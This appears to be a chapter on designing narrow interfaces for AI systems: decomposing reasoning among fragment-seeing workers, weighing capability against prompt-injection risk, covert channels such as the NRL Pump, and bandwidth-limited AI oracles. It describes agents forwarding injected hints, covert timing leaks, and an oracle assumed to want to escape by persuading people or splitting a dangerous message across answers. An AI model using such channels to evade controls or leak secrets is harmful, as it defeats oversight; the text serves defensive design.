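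## Reasoning split among workers who see only fragments

Speech and driving pipelines have only a few parts, and each part has access to a large share of the problem. Some proposals for safe AI go much further and divide a single line of reasoning among thousands of workers, each of whom sees a small piece of it. This loses capability if the workers miss something that only a reader of the whole would notice.

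The best-known proposal is iterated amplification, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person, the overseer, answers a hard question by breaking it up and giving the pieces to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to answer such questions directly, minimizing the average difference between its answers and the overseer's. The overseer uses copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the process repeats. With enough repetitions, the assistant should approach what a huge tree of overseers could work out together, each doing a small part of the work.

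### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that people were picturing two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or the assistants' answers. It can pass other material along unread, as the privileged model does in Willison's design.

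Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) probably wouldn't. Saunders estimated that this range is equivalent to two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. The scheduling assistant's list of three time slots, at 18 bits, is below this range. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing handoff, at about 109 bits with three code regions, is above it. However, Christiano was mainly worried about inputs that could corrupt whoever read them, and the handoff's fields can only point to places in the code.

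A corrupting input might be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or an image designed to confuse the viewer. A corrupted overseer could repeat the input in its answers and corrupt the overseers that read them. The risk grows with the size of the tree. If one question in a million contained a corrupting input, a tree of a million independent questions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Restricting the inputs to a small set lets developers look for the dangerous ones in advance.

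Saunders adds that if the set of possible inputs is finite, a table of the human overseer's response to each one could replace the overseer. At one minute per response, 10⁸ entries would take 190 years of non-stop work, which a large team could manage, while 10³⁰ entries are out of reach. If no number of copies of a fixed table could do a task together, a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't do it either.

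### What the small view leaves out

People use a lot of knowledge they can't put into words, and they can apply much of it only when they see the whole task. Christiano accepts that a low-bandwidth overseer would translate sentences less well than an ordinary person, because it would see only small pieces of the text. It might have to rely on outside translations and work out how to use them safely.

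Christiano was more hopeful about recognizing images. In an informal game, two debaters argued about what a picture showed. One might say it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend the claim about the ears with a claim about two lines meeting at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could see. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of overseers could therefore classify images by following such claims in reverse. But the debaters had seen the whole picture and knew which details to bring up. A tree of overseers without that knowledge might have to examine far more details.

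Splitting a question can also make the answer less safe. In Saunders's example, an assistant has to decide what its user wants done. If one worker describes the user's values and another picks the action that best fits the description, the second worker is optimizing for an approximation and may choose something the user would hate.

In a later forum discussion about overseeing amplified models, one researcher judged a low-bandwidth overseer unlikely to be competitive, meaning that systems without the restriction would outperform it. The researcher preferred to keep a high-bandwidth overseer and filter out strange inputs. The other participant didn't dispute this but asked whether anyone had written the argument up and whether Christiano agreed, since he had last seemed evenly split between the two approaches. Elsewhere, someone suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system designs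 the rules for a low-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth system would then see fewer inputs, but a corrupting input could still reach it while it was writing the rules.

### Ten minutes each

This discussion included no measurements. Ought (2018), a research organization, had begun using volunteers to study whether people can divide up hard thinking. Its Relay project looked at the strategies people come up with when the software doesn't force them to work through a tree of questions and answers.

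In relay programming, each person works on a problem for about ten minutes and leaves notes for the next. A suitable problem might be finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. An experienced programmer could probably solve it in a few hours but would not get close in ten minutes. Some parts of a problem can easily be written separately. A participant recalled that one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

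Success in such a trial would show that people who each understand only part of a solution can complete it by passing notes, but failure would be much weaker evidence, because a few volunteers with no practice at dividing problems don't represent a tree of thousands well. Measuring the capability cost would also require comparing the results with those of a programmer who worked alone on the same problem for the same total time. The trials can't settle whether a low-bandwidth overseer would work, because they restrict only time, and each programmer can still read the whole problem and pages of notes, which is far more than 100 bits.

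### Subquestions answered in separate contexts

Language models made controlled comparisons easier. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model actually reaches its answer. They used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

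When asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote two subquestions, one about each band. In one condition, it answered them in the same context as the original question. In the other, a fresh copy of the model answered each subquestion without seeing anything else, and a final step combined the answers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake (%) | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) |
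|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7 | – | 16.6 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions barely changed accuracy, but answering them in separate contexts lowered it by 3.8 points. If we treat the two conditions as independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 1 to 7 points. Ordinary reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no reasoning, and answering subquestions in separate contexts kept only a third of that gain.

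At least some of the loss came from badly written messages. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, and sometimes repeated it when no useful answer came back. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, so newer models may well lose less.

The separate contexts also kept out misleading information. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the workers answering the subquestions usually didn't receive the suggestion. In the table, accuracy on these questions was about 73% with separate contexts and 65% with ordinary reasoning, a gain of 8 points, compared with a loss of about 4 points on questions without misleading suggestions. Some bias remained, probably because the steps that wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer still had the user's message in context.

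These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the model is over three years old and the questions are short. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests newer reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-27B, on competition maths and graduate-level science problems, presented either alone or surrounded by irrelevant material. It finds that the extra material shortens the models' reasoning, which is a reason to expect some benefit from isolating workers. But because the extra material was all irrelevant, the experiment doesn't measure what a worker loses when the missing context matters.

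### A million steps without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. When researchers introduced the puzzle as a test of reasoning models in 2025, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

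In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk version with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. They gave each move to a fresh worker, which received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed on only those two.

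The workers lost nothing by not seeing the earlier moves, because the current position contains everything needed to choose the next one. Each disk is on one of three pegs and the order on each peg is fixed, so there are 3²⁰ positions, and specifying one takes 31.7 bits. Including the previous move adds at most another 7 bits. A full record would list more than half a million moves by the halfway point. Adding long numbers by hand also requires little information at each step, since each column needs only its own two digits and a 1-bit carry, however long the numbers are. EleutherAI, an AI research group, similarly got GPT-3 to complete arithmetic tasks it couldn't otherwise do by breaking them into smaller parts.

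Meyerson and colleagues also gave the workers the strategy, so no worker had to understand the whole puzzle. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one.

Even so, a worker that is right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. The software therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted one when it was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance of finishing s steps without an error is

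[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error at each step, if p = 99.9% | Chance of finishing all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

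Voting also works best when the pieces are small. Two samples can agree on a single move, but rarely on a long sequence unless both are entirely correct. With the same accuracy and voting lead, giving each worker 10,000 moves instead of one would make the whole task about 22,000 times as expensive.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer at some step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. The software reduced this risk by discarding badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because long answers often contained confused reasoning.

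Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether language models can carry out very long procedures. In early trials, other agents also had to work out how to divide the problem themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They write that the central question for how widely the method applies is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way.

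### When nobody knows which facts matter

Judging a long argument is much harder to divide. Suppose a 200-page report defines profit as profit before tax in its second chapter, then compares it with another company's profit after tax in the ninth. Each page is reasonable on its own. A worker who sees only the ninth chapter could ask for the definition, and asking can save many bits of communication, but the worker would have to suspect a problem first. Checking every pair of pages would catch this mistake but take 19,900 comparisons, and catching a mistake that involved three pages would take 1.3 million.

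The organization behind Relay tried something similar on a small scale in 2020. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step of an argument and not the review. They could tell some invalid arguments from valid ones by spotting implausible steps. This method can't be expected to catch an argument whose steps are all plausible but don't fit together.

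Research agents have the same difficulty because they have to decide what to keep before they know what the final answer will need. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) studied 600 recorded runs of research agents. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time, compared with about a third of the results when a search returned ten.

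Rong He treats the 57% as the share of findings that survive one summary, but the true share could be very different. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a useless search result, and it may learn from a result without mentioning it. The figure also describes a single agent's next turn, not a message between agents.

The paper uses this figure to predict how many findings reach the top of a tree of agents:

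findings that arrive = 0.57ᵏ · 0.94ᵏ⁻¹ · N⁰·⁶⁶,

where N is the number of findings at the bottom and k is the number of levels. The 0.94 is the estimated chance that an agent does what the agent above it asked. The exponent reflects how agents use a smaller share of their sources as they accumulate more. With 400 findings, a single agent would keep about 30 and a two-level tree about 16. In return, the top agent of the tree would read 20 summaries instead of 400 findings, so fewer errors could reach it directly. This is close to Christiano's reason for restricting what an overseer sees.

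The exact numbers depend on counting every unmentioned result as lost, but the contrast with Towers of Hanoi doesn't. In that puzzle, each worker passed on only a move and the resulting position, and voting could correct both. The designers knew in advance that the next worker would need nothing else. Voting helps much less with a summary, because several summarisers may all leave out a fact whose importance becomes clear only later.

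### Which tasks have split cheaply

Splitting has worked without a visible loss on procedures where a short, known state contains everything the next step needs, though Towers of Hanoi is the only large demonstration of this. Splitting worked next best on short factual questions, where one old model lost about 4 points, but the steps that divided the question and combined the answers still saw the whole question.

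None of these experiments gave low-bandwidth workers a long argument or an open-ended research task and compared the result with that of a model that reads everything. They therefore don't show whether workers limited to 100 bits each can match such a model on these tasks. The objection that a low-bandwidth overseer would be uncompetitive remains untested on the tasks Christiano proposed it for.

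## Choosing the width

Christiano could only guess that an overseer's inputs become dangerous somewhere between 27 and 100 bits. A team with a working system can measure how many tasks the system completes at each width and how often attacks get through. To choose a width, the team also has to estimate how much harm a successful attack would do.

### Weighing performance against harm

Let U(b) be the share of tasks the system completes at width b, and p(b) the chance that a task leads to a serious harm, such as a leaked customer database. L is the size of that harm in units of one completed task. If a completed task is worth $5 and the harm would cost $500, L is 100. The best width is the one that maximizes

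U(b) − p(b)·L.

The figures for U and p in this table are invented.

| Interface | U | p | Net value if L = 100 | Net value if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Wide | 0.62 | 0.047 | −4.08 | −46.38 |

The middle width is best when L is 100, and the narrowest is best when L is 1,000. The choice between two widths changes when L equals the extra performance divided by the extra risk. Going from narrow to middle adds 0.15 to U and 0.0005 to p, so it is worthwhile as long as L is below 300. Going from middle to wide is worthwhile only if L is below 0.43, which means the loss from the harm would have to be less than half the value of a completed task.

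L also affects how precisely the team has to measure U. If L is 100, the middle width's risk subtracts 0.05 from its net value, so the team only has to show that its task completion rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than the narrow width's. Measuring the 2-point gap between the middle and wide widths could take thousands of tasks, and the result wouldn't change the decision.

An attack success rate isn't the same as p(b), because it counts only tasks that someone attacks. Adapted attacks on Hu and colleagues' bug-fixer succeeded in 4.7% of attacked tasks. If attackers target one task in 1,000, p(b) is 0.000047. However, attackers may attack more often once they learn that a system is worth attacking, so a low rate of attacks in the past is weak evidence about the future.

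Restricting the receiver's actions reduces L. If a spending limit lowers L from 1,000 to 100 in the example, the middle width becomes the best choice, so it makes sense to decide what the receiver may do before choosing the width. If a harm is so large that no finite L seems right, such as one that would bankrupt the company, the team can set a maximum acceptable p(b) and choose the width with the highest U among those that meet it.

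### The worst message

An interface's width in bits determines whether a team can test every message, though it is a poor measure of risk. Jacob and colleagues' two review scores allow 121 messages, or about 7 bits. Testing the receiver on each message in 50 situations, five times each, takes about 30,000 runs. A note of 100 printable characters has 95¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 657 bits, so even a billion runs would cover practically none of them.

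Testing every message matters because an attacker who controls the sender can choose the most harmful one. Suppose 120 of the 121 messages are harmless and the other makes the receiver delete a file. If honest senders used all the messages equally often, the harmful one would turn up in fewer than 1% of tasks, but an attacker would send it every time. Designers should assume that attackers can gain this much control. When Hu and colleagues put instructions to copy an attacker's hint in a bug report, the agent that read the report forwarded the hint in every case.

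Averages can also hide the risk of leaking a secret. For example, a component that knows a random 40-bit password might always reveal the first 4 bits, or it might reveal the whole password in one run out of ten and otherwise signal only that it is withholding it. Both versions reveal about 4 bits on average. But after one run, an attacker has one chance in 69 billion of guessing the password from the first version and at least one chance in ten with the second. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives this kind of averaging as a reason why standard measures of information flow may be inadequate for judging leaks.

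### Messages that add up

A test of single messages can miss risks that appear over a whole task. Hu and colleagues optimized 20 malicious hints against their Safe Agent, and none made it carry out the attack in its next step. In whole tasks, where the agent could receive malicious hints repeatedly, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time. No successes in 20 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, so the first test couldn't have ruled out a rate of 4.7%. Teams should therefore estimate p(b) from complete tasks.

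Ordinary software can combine messages before they reach the receiving model. Fifty pairs of review scores could carry 346 bits, but the shopping assistant passes on only the two medians. Including half-points, these have at most 441 combinations, or less than 9 bits, however many reviews there are. One fake review among 50 has little effect on a median, whereas a model that saw every score might give an extreme one too much weight.

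An appendix to *L3M* describes a design, not yet implemented, for keeping a running total of the private information an agent might have leaked. The software would count the private bytes the agent reads and the bytes it sends afterwards. The agent can't have leaked more than the smaller total. If it reads 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has leaked at most 64 bytes. Applying the limit to each request separately and adding the results would give a limit of 100 bytes.

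The same design includes a way to make each message very small. A component with network access but no secrets lists N options, and a second component, which knows the secrets, replies with its choice. The reply reveals at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for 256 options, however much private material the second component has read. The options must not contain private information. A hundred choices among 256 options could still reveal 100 bytes.

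### Covert channels and the Pump

Computer security engineers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. A covert channel is a way for a program to pass on information in violation of the system's security policy, for example by varying how long it takes to respond. In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the US Department of Defense (1985) called more than 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and wanted systems to be able to log the use of channels that could exceed 1 bit every 10 seconds. It allowed some leakage because narrowing a channel often slows the system down for legitimate users.

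Limiting the rate of a channel doesn't limit the total it can leak. At 1 bit per second, a program can leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, pointed out that a channel can be dangerous even if its long-run rate is zero. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, but the first four bits arrive within 15 units. They proposed that designers also specify what length of message may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. For an AI interface, the equivalent is a limit on the number of bits that may cross during one task.

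Moskowitz and Kang also modelled how much one countermeasure disrupts legitimate use. In a database shared by 15 users, an update goes through only if nobody rejects it, so a malicious program can send a secret bit by rejecting an update or letting it pass. Random rejections by the other users hide the signal, but they also block honest updates. The values in the table are calculated from the model's formulas.

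| Chance that each user rejects an update | Leak in bits per update | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

The Pump, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, was meant to reduce leaks while slowing honest users less. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a low-security computer sending messages to a high-security one. The sender needs acknowledgements to know that its messages have arrived, but a malicious program on the high-security side can leak secrets by varying their timing. The Pump sits between the two computers, stores the messages and sends its own acknowledgements after random delays, whose average follows the high-security computer's recent speed.

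Honest traffic loses little, because the sender can't go faster than the receiver for long. A malicious program has to keep up each change of speed long enough to shift the average, so it can only signal slowly. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that a Pump with room for n messages reduces the worst-case leak to 1/n of its former rate. If an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, for example, the leak could reach 100 bits per second without these delays but only 1 bit per second with room for 100 messages. Under the Department of Defense's standards, 100 bits per second is the threshold for a "high" rate, and 1 bit per second is the threshold for an acceptable one.

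The estimate rested partly on judgement, because Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways of exploiting the Pump and didn't fully analyse the hardest one. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later derived an upper bound on the leak, but only for specific situations. Another design, the Quantized Pump, has a provable limit on the leak. According to the slides *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, one version ran at 90% of a comparison protocol's speed, and a version that needed less storage ran at 45%.

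Timing can also leak information, for example if a quarantined model takes longer to answer "no" than "yes". Software can remove the timing signal by releasing every answer after the same delay and replacing a late answer with a default. Every answer then takes as long as the slowest one allowed, but the receiver still gets all the content it was supposed to get.

### Oracles with short answers

Researchers have also proposed narrow interfaces for AI systems that might be hostile. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent and motivated to escape, and that some message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. Alternatively, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous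 message and allow only shorter messages.

This argument rests on a simple model, and Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't measure how short a dangerous message could be. They do show how such an oracle could be useful. It could pick from a list the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and be rewarded according to how that company then ranked. For a question whose answer is harder to measure, such as which research project to fund, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

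Combining short answers can defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit answer is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask each of two oracles for half the answer. Two halves that are safe separately could form a dangerous message together, and both oracles would gain if it worked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check and reward the first answer before they run the second oracle. A single oracle's objective must also include only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a message over several answers.

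Rewarding each answer separately doesn't stop prompt injection, because an attacker who writes both halves doesn't care about the reward. But with only 1,024 combinations, a team can test every one on the receiver instead of testing the 32 versions of each half separately.

### A procedure

Suppose a company wants an assistant to handle refund requests that arrive by email. A quarantined model reads the emails, and a privileged model can see the customer's orders and issue refunds.

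1. List the decisions the receiver has to make. Here it has to identify the order and then choose whether to refund it, replace it, refuse or pass the case to a person.
2. Estimate the smallest sufficient message. If the choice depends on which of eight recent orders the email is about and which of four complaints it makes, 32 messages are enough, or 5 bits. Sending the complaint is safer than sending "issue a refund", because the receiver can check a complaint of late delivery against the delivery records.
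3. Start with that message. Compare it with the wide baseline on tasks without attacks, then attack complete tasks.
4. Read the failures and add one field at a time. Keep a field if it raises U by more than it raises p·L. Then try removing each of the older fields.
5. Let the receiver ask questions from a fixed list, such as "Did the customer include a photo?" With at most five yes/no answers per case, this adds no more than 5 bits.
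6. Let the sender reason privately before it fills in the fields, and discard the reasoning.
7. Leave out what the receiver already knows. If the customer writes again, send only what has changed.
8. Send cases that don't fit the fields down a wider route with stronger checks.

Adding one field at a time can miss fields that are useful only together, like the ordered and delivered connector types in Chu and Shen's example. A team that relied on step 4 alone would reject both fields. To catch such pairs, a team can also start with a large set of fields and remove them one at a time.

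The stronger checks in step 8 can lower performance. In *VeriGrey* (2026), adding a detector that checked every tool result for injections cut an agent's success rate from 85.0% to 50.4% when there were no attacks, possibly because of false alarms. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares nine defences and reports a similar conflict between protection and performance. Rewording untrusted text or marking it off with delimiters hardly affected performance but gave little protection. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, was the best defence against one kind of attack, but the agent's utility score fell below 0.3. If the detector had the same effect on the refund assistant, the wide route might complete fewer tasks than the narrow one.

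Attackers may also be able to choose the route. If they can write emails that the system classifies as hard cases, they all will, and the system will be only as safe as its wide route. The model on that route should therefore have fewer powers. For example, it could draft a refund for a person to approve. The company would then have to include the reviewers' time when it calculates the benefit, because attackers could flood them with hard cases.

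### When either model changes

Replacing a model can change both U(b) and p(b), even though the width in bits stays the same. In Costa and colleagues' tests, hiding data in variables hurt GPT-4o much more than o1, so the best width for one may be wrong for the other. A new sender may select different facts or be easier to take over. A new receiver may misread a field the old one read correctly, or respond dangerously to a message the old one handled safely, so the company has to test every message again.

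Saving money on the receiver is particularly risky if the interface allows free text, because a cheaper model may be easier to hijack with a short message. If the company replaces both models, it should test them one at a time to learn which one caused any change.

The wide baseline also needs remeasuring when the receiver changes. Suppose a better receiver completes 80% of tasks with the full emails, up from 62%, but still 45% with the typed fields. The capability cost of the narrow interface has then risen from 17 points to 35, so adding a few more fields may now be worth the risk.

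Models can also change without an announcement. Fan gave this as the reason Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell about 30 points between tests. Rerunning a small fixed set of tasks and attacks every week would reveal a drop that large.

### When p(b) is unknown

Usually nobody knows p(b), because tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of. A team can start by calculating how low p(b) would have to be for a wider interface to be the better choice. In the invented example with L at 1,000, the middle width beats the narrow one only if it causes harm in fewer than 15 in 100,000 tasks (0.15/1,000).

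If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is about 3/n. It would therefore take about 20,000 failed attacks to show that the middle width meets the requirement if every real task might be attacked, or 200 if attackers target at most one task in 100. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and a new method could succeed much more often.

The team can rule out some widths without knowing p(b). If a wider interface allows every message that a narrower one does, and the receiver treats those messages the same way, an attacker can do at least as much harm through the wider one. The team should then reject the wider interface unless the system completes more tasks with it. This reasoning doesn't apply if the narrower interface allows a message that the wider one doesn't, because that message may be more harmful.

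When a team can't estimate p(b), it can assume that every attack succeeds and decide whether the result would be acceptable. If the refund assistant can only return the price of an order to the card that paid for it, and only once, the company can add up the most it could lose in a day. It can then choose the width at which the assistant completes the most tasks, as long as that limit holds whatever the messages contain. If the worst outcome is unacceptable at every useful width, a person should approve the action.
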